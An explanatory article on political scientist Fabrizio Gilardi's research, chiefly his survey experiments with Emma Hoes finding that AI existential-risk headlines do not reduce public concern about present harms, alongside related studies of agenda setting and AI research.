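# Fabrizio Gilardi's experiments on existential-risk narratives and concern about AI's present harms

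## Gilardi's work and the dispute over AI's future and present risks

Fabrizio Gilardi is a political scientist at the University of Zurich who studies how digital technology, including artificial intelligence (AI), becomes a political problem. In 2024 he and Emma Hoes, of the same department, tested the distraction hypothesis, a claim that critics of the AI industry often make. It holds that existential-risk narratives, in which advanced systems escape human control and catastrophe or extinction may follow, draw attention away from AI's immediate harms, such as biased decisions, misinformation, deepfakes and job loss. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reported on three experiments with 10,800 participants and found no consistent evidence of distraction in what people worry about. Critics have meant several things by "distraction", so how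 much this finding settles depends on which meaning is used.

### From regulators to digital politics

Gilardi received his doctorate in Lausanne in 2004 and has been a full professor in Zurich since 2015. The earliest papers in his *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) are about independent regulators. Governments give these agencies powers over sectors such as telecommunications or energy, and ministers then cannot easily direct them. One of the papers compares the formal independence of regulators in 17 countries and seven sectors.

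Agencies of this kind spread from country to country, and Gilardi next studied policy diffusion, the spread of policies between governments. Gilardi (2016) lists three broad mechanisms on which the field agrees. A government may learn, adopting a policy because it worked elsewhere. It may emulate, adopting a policy because respectable governments have it. Or it may compete, for example by cutting taxes because a neighbour did and it fears losing firms.

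Most research on policy diffusion focuses on the adoption of policies. In *Policy Diffusion* (2018), Gilardi, Shipan and Wueest studied the earlier stage, when people are still arguing about what the issue is. They collected more than 52,000 newspaper paragraphs on smoking restrictions, covering 49 US states, and analyzed them with topic models, which find groups of words that tend to occur together. They used these models to estimate how the press presented the restrictions, and how far earlier adoptions of such policies predicted how the press did so. The article appeared in a journal in 2021, by which time Gilardi had turned mostly to digital technology.

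### Problem definition and frames

Problem definition, the contest over what kind of problem an issue is, connects the smoking study to the later work on AI. In *Problem Definition in the Digital Democracy (PRODIGI)*, the outline of a research project, Gilardi writes that no issue inherently requires a political response. Political actors have to argue that something is a particular kind of problem and then tie it to a policy.

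People can agree on the facts about content moderation, the removal of posts and accounts by social media companies, and still disagree about what needs fixing. Suppose a platform deletes several thousand abusive posts a day. Someone who thinks the problem is hate speech will say the platform deletes too little, and will favor removal deadlines backed by fines. Someone who thinks the problem is that private companies decide what citizens may say will see the deletions themselves as the harm, and will favor limits on removal and a right of appeal. Persuading people of one view of the problem therefore goes a long way toward persuading them of the law that fits it. Gilardi co-wrote a 2022 article on one such dispute, the Twitter debate over Donald Trump's ban.

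A frame is a way of presenting an issue that stresses one side of it and leaves others out. A single headline can contain a frame. Problem definition is the longer struggle in which politicians, companies, journalists and campaigners promote competing frames.

In the short book *Digital Technology, Politics, and Policy-Making* (2022), Gilardi argues that there is no neutral answer to whether digital technology is, on balance, good or bad for democracy. The answer depends on the aspect examined and on one's values, because technology and politics have become so hard to separate. This implies that technical expertise will not settle what to regulate. For example, researchers can measure how much speech a platform removes, but a parliament would still have to judge whether the removal is a solution or a problem.

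PRODIGI, which ran from 2021 to 2025 on an Advanced Grant of 2.5 million euros from the European Research Council, was the large-scale version of this programme. Gilardi set it four objectives:

1. a theory of problem definition that takes account of digital technology, and in particular of political communication that bypasses newspapers and other gatekeepers;
2. computational methods for measuring problem definition in large bodies of text;
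3. an analysis of how the United States and Germany define the problems that digital technology poses for democracy, drawing on social media posts, news, press releases, parliamentary debates and party manifestos;
4. survey experiments on whether frames change people's opinions.

The second objective helps explain why a political scientist would study language models as tools for classifying text, and the third helps explain why he would study what puts issues on the political agenda. The AI experiments closely fit the fourth, although they were not part of the original plan. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, lists PRODIGI under a 2019 call for proposals, three years before ChatGPT was released.

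Gilardi also sits on the Advisory Committee of AlgorithmWatch CH, a Swiss organisation concerned with the effects of algorithms on society, and advises its staff and board on strategy. Any bias from that post would probably favour people who want more attention for present harms, but his experiments did not support their claim.

### The dispute of 2023

The dispute over AI's future and present risks predates ChatGPT, but it became much more prominent after OpenAI released the chatbot in late 2022. In March 2023 Elon Musk and others signed an open letter that warned of a profound risk to humanity and called for a temporary halt to development. In May Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, announced that he was leaving Google to speak freely about the dangers. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, responded to both within weeks. They wrote that experts had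 been warning for years about risks that were "real and here now", and that the public should recognise when someone presents science fiction as science.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as "a global priority". Hinton signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leader of Meta did. The signatories did not ask anyone to drop present harms, and in the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), its director, Dan Hendrycks, named misinformation and malicious use among the immediate risks and asked governments and industry to confront the threat to human existence as well. Critics objected to the effect they expected the statement to have, whatever its signatories intended.

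*Nature* made that complaint in a June 2023 editorial, calling in the headline for people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues identify two charges in the editorial. The first is that doomsday talk feeds a race between nations to build AI, which brings technology firms investment and weakens the case for regulating them. The second is that such talk lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion and shuts other people out.

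Alex Hanna, of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily M. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, were blunter in *Scientific American*'s *AI Causes Real Harm*. Their list of existing dangers includes wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care. They argued that corporate laboratories publish pseudoscientific reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". They also argued that language models cannot reason, and the models' progress since then has weakened that claim. The harms they list do not depend on it, however, since a face-recognition system can get an innocent person arrested without any reasoning. Bender repeated the charge of misdirection in May 2026, when she told the BBC that alarming talk from AI companies distracts from environmental destruction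 and the exploitation of labour, as the Tech Policy Lab at the University of Washington noted.

The philosopher Huw Price challenges the *Nature* editorial in *Big bang, low bar* (2024). He starts from a rule of risk management: the worse a possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before one may ignore it. By his rough count, commercial aviation has one serious accident in ten million flights, and he thinks a risk to the whole species should be no higher than that. Anyone who dismisses the risk therefore has to be very sure that it is low enough, and Price doubts that *Nature*'s editors had the expertise for that. This is a good argument for taking extinction seriously, but a much weaker one against the distraction hypothesis, because a risk can deserve attention and still take that attention from something else. Price grants that time and money are finite and recommends a "joined-up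 approach" to short-term and long-term risks. The summer before, Jan Brauner and Alan Chan had argued for discussing both in their *TIME* article *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023).

### Four narratives

In *We need to understand the effect of narratives about generative AI* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2024), Gilardi, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, Abraham Bernstein, Steffen Staab and Anita Gohdes argue that two camps are too few to describe this debate, and they distinguish four narratives. The first is the existential-risk narrative. The second is "effective accelerationist", and its supporters want AI built fast because it could solve global problems, and put the existential risk at or near zero. The third deals only with real and immediate risks to society, such as deepfake pornography, the environmental cost of AI and unequal access to it. The fourth is the "balanced risks" narrative, whose supporters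 want policy to address existential and immediate risks together and look for connections between them.

The distraction hypothesis is part of the third narrative, so it is an argument made by one side of the dispute as well as a research question. Gilardi himself seems to sympathize with the fourth narrative. When the experiments were published, he said in a University of Zurich press release that public discourse "shouldn't be 'either-or.'"

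The article classes 46% of news articles on generative AI as negative, according to *Anita Gohdes* (2024), an account of the article by the Hertie School, the Berlin school where Gohdes teaches. It warns that whichever narrative dominates can skew research priorities and policy at the expense of less-publicised concerns, and that commercial or political interests may be behind it. The count cannot show any of this, because it groups articles about deepfakes with articles about extinction and doesn't measure how either affects readers. The article therefore mainly calls for independent research on where the narratives come from and what effects they have.

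### Three versions of the distraction hypothesis

"Distraction" can happen in people's heads, in the news and in politics, or in the budgets and staffing of institutions. Each needs different evidence.

The psychological version of the claim is that people who hear about extinction worry less about immediate harms. A researcher can test this by showing warnings of catastrophe to only some people, then asking everyone about bias or misinformation. The wording of the questions matters, because someone may worry about bias as much as before but still rank it below catastrophe. Reading a few headlines in a survey is also much less exposure than following the news for years.

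The second version concerns agenda setting, the process by which some issues gain the attention of media, politicians and the public while others do not. It holds that talk of existential risk leads journalists and politicians to give immediate harms less attention. This is plausible because space on a front page and time in parliament are limited, while a person's capacity for worry may not be. A researcher could test it by counting articles, speeches and bills over time and looking for a fall in attention to present harms after a surge of existential talk. But ChatGPT probably increased attention to both at once, and even if coverage of bias rose along with coverage of extinction, it might have risen further without the competition. Sudden events help because a researcher can compare the weeks before and after the extinction statement, when little else about the technology had changed.

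Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, and some of their evidence concerns politicians. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk from the largest models, while President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job displacement. These examples show that politicians kept dealing with present harms, but not how much more they would have done if nobody had been talking about extinction. One of the paper's seven authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

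The institutional version of the argument is that governments, funders and universities give immediate harms less money, expertise and regulation. Hanna and Bender emphasize this charge most, and it could be true even if public opinion never changed. A ministry might move ten officials from discrimination cases to a catastrophic-risk unit after a few meetings with executives, and opinion polls would not detect the change. The evidence would have to come from budgets, grant awards, staff lists and enforcement records, ideally compared with those from places where the existential-risk narrative had less influence.

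There is little such evidence. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues point out that ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction, and that a richer field could fund work on both kinds of risk. They concede some trade-offs. For instance, removing bias from training data is a priority on some views of AI's present risks but may look useless on some views of its existential risks. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people attribute human qualities to AI, reaches a similar conclusion. It says the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi count against a simple individual-level hypothesis but leave open what happens to agendas, funding, expertise and regulation. For the opposing view, it cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas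 can obscure documented harms.

The versions are only loosely connected. Politicians would probably notice if voters stopped caring about biased algorithms, but voters' continued concern doesn't guarantee that a regulator will stay concerned too.

### How a survey experiment works

Hoes and Gilardi tested the psychological version with survey experiments. An ordinary survey could only show whether people who read a lot about extinction worry less about bias. Such people may also differ from others in education, politics or temperament, any of which could explain the gap. Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned respondents to see headlines about existential risks, immediate risks or AI's benefits, or to a control group that saw none. With enough people, random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything else, so the researchers can attribute differences in their answers to the headlines.

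They also preregistered the studies, publicly filing their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting the data. Readers can check the article against these plans, which makes it harder for researchers to run many comparisons and present only the striking ones as what they had been looking for all along. The plans for the three studies contained 69 hypotheses.

Testing so many hypotheses makes false positives likely. A P value is the probability of finding a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines in fact had no effect. By convention, researchers treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant. At that threshold, 69 tests of headlines that had no effect would still produce between three and four "significant" results on average. An adjusted P value corrects for this. The simplest correction multiplies each P value by the number of tests, so with 69 tests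 a P value of 0.001 becomes 0.069 and is no longer significant. Other methods are less severe. One of the comparisons that Hoes and Gilardi report is significant before adjustment, with a P value of 0.04, but not after it, with a P value of 0.25.

A high P value does not prove that there was no effect, because a real effect may be too small for the sample to distinguish from chance. Telling a small effect from no effect requires looking at the size of the estimate and the uncertainty around it.

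## Three experiments on whether warnings of catastrophe reduce concern about present harms

Hoes and Gilardi ran the three experiments between February and June 2024 on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. All three used the same basic design. One group read five headlines about AI's existential risks, another read five about its immediate risks, and a third read five about its benefits, each with the opening lines of the story. These groups and a control group, which saw no headlines, then answered questions about what AI might do.

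Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that a warning about human extinction and a report on biased software would sound as if they came from the same newspaper. Otherwise, a difference between the groups might have come from an outlet's tone or political slant. But people often encounter the existential-risk narrative in more sensational forms, such as a tabloid front page or a video clip, and those may affect them differently.

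Study 1 ran on 1 February with 3,000 participants in the United States. Study 2 ran on 21 May with 1,500 participants in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. Study 3 ran on 13 June with 4,800 participants in the United States. Hoes and Gilardi balanced the samples for gender and ideology, and nobody could take part more than once.

### Capability, likelihood and impact

Study 1 measured what Hoes and Gilardi call capability. Participants rated, from 1 to 5, how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" a particular problem. The wording is ambiguous, because someone who thinks that AI could help to start a pandemic, but that governments will prevent it, could reasonably answer 5 because AI is capable of it or 1 because it won't happen. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that the question mixed up how likely an outcome is with how bad it would be.

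In Study 2 they therefore asked participants to rate, from 1 to 10, an outcome's likelihood within the next ten years and its impact, meaning how significant it would be if it occurred. In Study 3 they kept both questions and brought back the one about capability, using the old five-point scale as well as a ten-point one so that the results could be compared with those of both earlier studies.

In Studies 1 and 2, each person rated one randomly chosen statement about existential risks, one about immediate risks and one about benefits, while in Study 3 each person rated all the statements in random order. Hoes and Gilardi also ran a factor analysis, which finds groups of statements that people tend to rate alike. Existential and immediate risks formed separate groups, so the ratings did not simply reflect one general fear of AI.

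### What changed after people read about catastrophe

The table gives the effects of the existential-risk headlines. A P value of 0.00 means one below 0.005.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | P | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
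| Capability, immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact, immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.00 | 0.051 |
| Impact, immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

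The first three rows show that the headlines affected people's views on catastrophe. This matters for interpreting the other results, because headlines without that effect could hardly have distracted anyone from bias.

Six of the seven estimates for immediate risks are above zero, whereas the distraction hypothesis predicts they would be below zero. In Study 1, people who had read about catastrophe thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms, and that result holds after adjustment. The increases in the later studies are smaller or less certain, so the experiments don't show that warnings of extinction reliably make people worry more about misinformation.

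The exception is perceived impact in Study 2, which fell by 0.42 points. Relative to the length of the scale, this fall is about as large as the rise in capability in Study 1. Distraction could plausibly have this effect, since someone who has just read about the end of humanity may think a biased hiring system is as likely as before but less serious by comparison. Hoes and Gilardi describe the result as a trend because its adjusted P value is just above the usual threshold of 0.05. When they repeated the measurement with more people in Study 3, the estimate was slightly positive.

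### How large a fall Study 3 rules out

The high P value in Study 3 leaves open how large a fall in perceived impact the study could have missed. Hoes and Gilardi do not give the uncertainty around the estimate in the text, but a reader can work it out from the numbers they do give. With a sample this large, a P value of 0.45 means that the estimate lies about 0.755 standard errors from zero. A 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate:

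- standard error ≈ 0.11 ÷ 0.755 ≈ 0.15
- 95% interval ≈ 0.11 ± 0.29, or −0.18 to +0.40

Study 3's results are therefore compatible with a small increase in perceived impact, no change, or a fall of up to about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, but they are hard to reconcile with a fall of half a point. By the same calculation, the results for likelihood and for capability on the ten-point scale are hard to reconcile with a fall of more than 0.2 points.

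A much smaller study could have produced the same estimate of +0.11 with a standard error of 0.6. That result would also have been non-significant, but its 95% confidence interval would have run from about −1.1 to +1.3. A headline reporting "no effect" would have been misleading, because the study could have missed a fall of a whole point.

Study 2 complicates this. Its P value for impact implies a standard error of at most 0.15, so its interval runs from −0.71 to −0.13 at the widest and hardly overlaps with that of Study 3. If the true effect were the same in both studies, estimates this far apart would occur only about 1% of the time. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence for a real difference, because picking the largest disagreement among several outcomes turns up a gap this large more often. Still, chance may not fully explain the gap.

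Half the participants in Study 2 were British, which may have affected the results. The longer questionnaire in Study 3 may also have mattered, because everyone, including the control group, rated the full set of statements about existential risks. If thinking about extinction makes other problems look smaller, the questionnaire could have had that effect on people who had seen no headlines, which would have hidden some of the difference between the groups.

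The adjustment of P values also deserves some suspicion here. It reduces the risk of false positives, but it also makes it easier to conclude that an effect is absent. Without the adjustment, the fall in Study 2 is clearly significant. Hoes and Gilardi answer this concern well by running the test again instead of relying on the adjustment alone. A plain average of the two estimates is about −0.15, less than a fiftieth of the length of the scale. A small fall in perceived impact is therefore still possible, but the experiments don't support the idea that warnings of catastrophe stop people from thinking about present harms.

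### Were people "much more concerned" about present harms?

A second claim in the article's abstract is that respondents are "much more concerned" with AI's immediate risks than with its existential ones. This difference doesn't depend on the headlines. In Study 3, people rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms and those harms as more likely to occur within ten years, but they rated the impact of the two kinds of risk about equally.

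None of these questions measures how worried people are. Biased decisions and misinformation already exist, so even someone very afraid of extinction should rate them as more likely. A person who sees a 10% chance of catastrophe within ten years and regards deepfakes as a certainty would fit the pattern in Study 3, but might worry only about the catastrophe. The ten-year limit also leaves out any disaster people expect later.

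The similar ratings for impact are also hard to interpret, because the scale stops at 10. A participant who gives mass unemployment an 8 can rate human extinction only two points higher, however much worse they think it would be. The conclusion that people found immediate harms more probable is safer than the conclusion that they found them more worrying.

The publicity for the study nevertheless led with the stronger version. The University of Zurich titled its press release *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, and Hoes announced the article on social media by writing that people consistently put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". One commentator who takes extinction seriously accepted the experimental finding but thought the phrase "sci-fi doom" wholly inappropriate. The commentator added that if Hoes had a bias, it was apparently against existential-risk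 warnings, which makes it easier to trust the finding that such warnings don't reduce concern about present harms.

### Ratings, rankings and petitions

Participants rated each risk on a separate scale, so they could give every risk a 10. Critics who speak of distraction are often concerned with something limited, such as a voter's attention or the one issue someone will write to a politician about. If someone's worry about bias stayed at 8 while their worry about extinction rose from 5 to 9, the ratings would show no distraction, even though bias would no longer be their top concern.

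Rankings have the opposite problem, because if extinction moves up a list, something else has to move down, even if nobody cares about it any less. An experiment that used only rankings would therefore almost certainly find "distraction" whenever the headlines moved extinction up the list. The best test would use both kinds of measure, and Hoes and Gilardi collected both. Their 19 outcomes include rankings of risks by impact and by likelihood, support for a petition on responsible AI development, willingness to sign it, and support for AI policies. Nine of the 19 outcomes cover capability, likelihood and impact, and the text of this short article gives no results for the other ten.

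This gap matters because the missing outcomes are the closest to politics, but it does not look like an attempt to hide an awkward result. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered the distraction hypothesis in all three studies, so they did not pick it out of the 69 hypotheses afterwards. They also put the data and code in a public archive, where anyone can analyse the remaining outcomes.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, did force people to choose between messages. They showed 1,063 people in the United States four messages at a time, from a set of 18, and asked which would be most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Each person did this 15 times. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst. Trippenbach and his colleagues work for organisations that want to mobilise the public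 on AI, so they had a practical interest in finding the most effective message. Their experiment compares the appeal of messages but doesn't test whether one message weakens another. Still, the results suggest that existential risk would not easily replace jobs as most people's main concern about AI.

People's opinions and their willingness to act can also move in different directions. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested this with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. They showed some participants an invented political statement about automation, AI and the economy that was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced. The balanced statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by four percentage points, but both it and the optimistic statement lowered willingness to sign a petition by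 about three points. Almost 43% of all participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did.

These statements were about jobs, not extinction, so the result doesn't show that existential-risk narratives discourage action. It does show why ratings of capability and impact cannot settle whether they do. An existential-risk headline could make someone less inclined to do anything about biased algorithms without changing their opinion of them.

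### Longer exposure and later experiments

The experiments measured the effect of five headlines in the same session that participants read them. That effect may wear off by the next day, in which case the results overstate what a headline does. Alternatively, small effects may build up in someone who reads about extinction every week for two years. A single session cannot distinguish between these possibilities, which have opposite implications for the distraction hypothesis.

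In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) used longer texts. They mainly studied whether describing AI in human terms affects readers' views, but they also gave 97 people a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risks and other major harms. Afterwards, these readers had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The team analysed the answers with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data and, unlike P values, can provide evidence that an effect is absent. On a combined measure of whether AI will match or replace human workers, the data favoured little or no change by about seven to one.

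This agrees with Hoes and Gilardi, but the evidence is limited. The measure also included questions such as whether people would prefer an AI doctor, which differs from worrying about unemployment. The packet mixed catastrophe with other harms, and the analysis compared the same readers before and after reading it, with no control group. Rather surprisingly, the result for fears of losing control over AI was inconclusive.

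Kestin and Soares (2026) studied a still longer exposure in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. They surveyed 89 people who attended a talk and discussion at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Soares co-wrote. After the event, the median estimate of the probability that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment was 70%. People who choose to attend such an event are not typical of the public. They were also asked only about this risk and its priority, not about bias or job loss, so the survey doesn't show whether warnings of catastrophe distract people from present harms.

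Better evidence supports the idea that fears about AI spread from one subject to another. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, had 2,142 people in the United States read a positive message about AI and the environment, a negative one, or none. The negative message, about energy use, lowered people's view of AI's environmental impact by 29 points on a scale from −100 to 100. It also lowered their view of AI's effect on humanity in general by more than 10 points. Positive messages had no such wider effect. In this experiment, a message about a present harm worsened views of AI in general, whereas Hoes and Gilardi tested how warnings of catastrophe affect concern about present harms. The rise in perceived capability in Study 1 looks like the same kind of spread in the opposite direction, and both results fit badly with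 the idea that one worry crowds out another.

All three of Hoes and Gilardi's experiments also measured opinion in the first half of 2024, when an AI catastrophe was easier to dismiss as fiction. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) found many focus-group participants sceptical of future risks in its first round. The second round added an account of a recent AI incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Most participants had not heard of it, many were horrified, and the warnings no longer seemed implausible to them. The focus groups were small and the comparison was not randomised, but the change points to a weakness in any experiment from 2024, because warnings that people half believe may distract them from present harms less than warnings they find fully convincing.

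### How others have used the result

*extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites the experiments as good news in arguing about how to win public support for AI regulation. Its author, a technology entrepreneur, wants campaigners to begin with concrete harms and relies mainly on a trial of 3,467 British adults by Social Change Lab, a research group. According to the post, extinction scored 14 out of 100 for willingness to act, against 58 for job loss and 100 for environmental harm. If those figures are right, a campaign that leads with extinction may fail to mobilise people even if it doesn't make them less worried about other things. Hoes and Gilardi's result bears only on the critics' complaint that extinction warnings reduce concern about present harms, not on the campaigners' complaint that they fail to mobilise people.

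In the press release, Hoes concluded that discussing long-term risks does "not automatically" make people less alert to present problems. This modest claim fits the evidence better than the flat denial in the article's title. Gilardi went further, advising that public discourse should not be "either-or". The experiments support that advice to the extent that they show people can take in a warning about catastrophe without becoming less concerned about other problems.

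When the article was published, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, said he had been wrong to fear that warnings of catastrophe would distract from AI's present harms, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier for other reasons. He thought the fear had proved unfounded both for individual opinion and for the coalitions of advocates who influence policy. He cited Biden's 2023 executive order, where people worried about AI safety and people worried about AI ethics had benefited from each other's efforts despite their reluctance to work together.

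## What gets attention in politics, the media and AI research

Hoes and Gilardi measured what individuals thought, so critics can accept their result and still hold that attention to existential risk has displaced immediate harms in newspapers, parliaments and research budgets. Knowing how issues gain attention helps in judging that claim, and Gilardi had studied this in Swiss politics before ChatGPT existed.

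### Who followed whom in Swiss politics

In *Social Media and Political Agenda Setting*, Gilardi, Gessler and colleagues (2021) asked whether newspapers, parties or individual politicians set the political agenda in Switzerland. They collected about 2.78 million articles from 84 newspapers, 6,500 tweets from official party accounts and 210,000 tweets from politicians who ran in the 2019 national election, all from 2018 and 2019. They used automated classification to measure the share of attention each group gave each day to the environment, gender equality, Europe and immigration.

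In a survey during the 2019 campaign, about 15% of Swiss voters paid attention to political news on social media, while more than 50% did so in newspapers. But journalists watch politicians' accounts and quote from them, so a tweet can reach people who never use Twitter.

To estimate influence, the team used vector autoregression, a model in which several quantities each depend on the recent past of all of them. For newspapers and a single issue, a simplified version is:

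- Z(newspapers, today) = constant + weighted sum of Z(newspapers), Z(parties) and Z(politicians) on each of the last seven days + error

Z is the log odds of attention, log(Y / (1 − Y)), where Y is the share of a group's output that deals with the issue. The researchers used log odds because most issues get almost no attention on most days and a great deal on a few. Parties and politicians have their own equations. The newspapers' equation includes their past coverage because a paper that covers the climate on Monday will probably do so on Tuesday, whatever the parties tweet. The parties' tweets count as influential only if they improve the prediction beyond that. The full model also includes press releases and other organisations' tweets.

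The team then simulated what happens when one group's attention to an issue jumps from 0% to 10% for one day, and added up the other groups' responses over a week. After such a jump in party tweets about the environment, newspapers' attention to the issue rose by about three percentage points, or about 800 articles in an average week. For gender equality, the rise was about 1.5 points and was not statistically significant.

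Influence also ran in the other direction, so the researchers subtracted one effect from the other. They had expected parties to lead both newspapers and politicians, and newspapers to lead politicians. The two effects were about equal in almost every comparison. The exception was the environment, where newspapers responded to parties about two points more than parties responded to newspapers. This surprised the researchers, who doubted that parties could draw more attention to the subject after the climate strikes had made it so prominent. They suggest that the strikes made the public, and therefore the press, more receptive to what parties said about the environment.

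"Leading" in this model means predicting. If activists announce a climate strike a week ahead, parties may tweet about it at once while newspapers wait until the day of the strike. Because the model includes no measure of protests, it would attribute the newspaper coverage to the parties even though the strike caused it.

If attention to AI works as attention to the environment did in Switzerland, a warning from prominent people could increase coverage of a subject already in the news, as AI was when the extinction statement appeared in May 2023. The distraction hypothesis also requires that coverage of one problem reduce coverage of another. Gilardi and colleagues did not estimate that effect because they modeled each issue separately. Immigration and Europe, usually prominent issues in Swiss politics, did stay in the background during the 2019 campaign while the environment dominated it.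 The environment may have displaced them, but the same pattern could occur in a year with little news about immigration.

The method could test the agenda-setting version of the distraction hypothesis with one change. A researcher would sort coverage of AI into existential risk and immediate harms, then include past attention to existential risk in the equation for attention to immediate harms. A negative effect would be evidence of distraction.

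### Who studies AI's effects on society

The problems that scientists choose to study affect what regulators can later know about. In *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025) examined whether research on ethics and society comes from interdisciplinary teams, as policy guidelines often assume. They analysed 101,919 papers posted between 2014 and 2024 on arXiv, an open repository widely used in AI.

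They classified authors by their earlier publications. An author with at least 90% of those publications in one broad area (computer science and engineering, natural sciences and medicine, or social sciences and humanities) received only that area's label. Everyone else received two labels. A team counted as computer-science-only if no member had a label from another area.

To detect societal content, the researchers trained a classifier on about 1,000 hand-labelled sentences and applied it to abstracts, introductions and conclusions. They also had a language model extract each paper's main research question, and classified that question the same way. The main question was societal in 35% of papers by teams with social scientists or humanists but no natural scientists, compared with 8% of papers by computer-science-only teams.

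The table's 2014 and 2024 columns give each group's share of all the societal sentences in that year's papers. The last row's shares are what remains after subtracting the other two rows' shares.

| Team | Societal sentences in an average paper | Share of all societal sentences, 2014 | Share, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science only | 7.8% | 49.0% | 71.2% |
| With social scientists or humanists | 20.9% | 25.7% | 3.8% |
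| Other mixed teams | 12.5–13.2% | 25.3% | 25.0% |

Computer scientists can write most of the societal research even though a smaller share of their papers is societal, because they write many more papers. Suppose they publish 900 papers, 8% of them societal, and teams with social scientists publish 100, 35% of them societal. That makes 72 societal papers from the computer scientists and 35 from the teams with social scientists. If those teams published only 20 papers, they would contribute 7 societal ones, and the computer scientists' share of societal papers would rise from 67% to 91% without any change in what the computer scientists write about.

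Something like this did happen, since teams with social scientists or humanists produced a shrinking share of all papers. Markus and colleagues think computer scientists changed as well, and their other results support this. The share of papers by computer-science-only teams was stable over the decade, and the overall level of societal content had no clear trend. If both had stayed constant, the rise from 49.0% to 71.2% would mean that the average computer-science-only paper had roughly 45% more societal content in 2024 than in 2014.

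They offer three possible reasons. Large conferences now ask for statements on ethics or social impact, which may have changed habits. The field may also have moved from basic methods to applications, where social questions are harder to avoid. Or some people who study society with computational methods may now publish so much in computer science that the 90% rule counts them as computer scientists. In that case, part of the decline of social science would come from how researchers are classified.

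The advantage of teams that include social scientists over computer-science-only teams shrinks from 13 percentage points to under 6 after controlling for year, subfield, team size and paper length. Much of the original gap probably reflects the subfields in which social scientists publish.

None of this tests the distraction hypothesis directly, because the annotators' instructions list AI safety as a societal concern alongside fairness, privacy, misinformation and public health. A computer scientist who dropped a project on biased hiring to study how AI systems might escape human control could produce just as much "societal" text as before. Separate labels for existential risk and immediate harms would fix this. The study does provide evidence about expertise, one of the things critics say existential risk diverts. It found that people trained in social science and the humanities have a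 smaller part in technical research on AI's social effects, but it did not find that existential risk is the reason.

### Do governance agendas hide present harms?

Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024), most of whom work at the Alan Turing Institute in London, argue in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* that the focus on existential risk has skewed institutions' priorities. They reviewed 167 papers about foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots, and sorted the risks and harms into 14 categories that affect individuals, society or the natural environment. Bias and discrimination came up especially often, but the papers also covered privacy violations, the exploitation of workers who prepare training data, and the use of natural resources.

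They contrast this evidence with two 2023 initiatives, the UK's AI Safety Summit and the G7's Hiroshima process. In their view, both prioritised technical safety and speculative catastrophes, which left a "visibility gap" around harms that researchers had already documented. They add that AI disproportionately harms marginalised communities, which have little say in its development or regulation. On this account, well-known harms can be left off a summit's agenda because the people who suffer them are not invited.

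The review is good evidence that the harms exist, but Domínguez Hernández and colleagues did not measure how the summit or the G7 divided their time. The charge does seem to fit the summit, where three of the four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk and the fourth with democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to handle bias, misinformation and job losses. If they were right, the summit's agenda would be a distraction only if work on those problems slowed down elsewhere.

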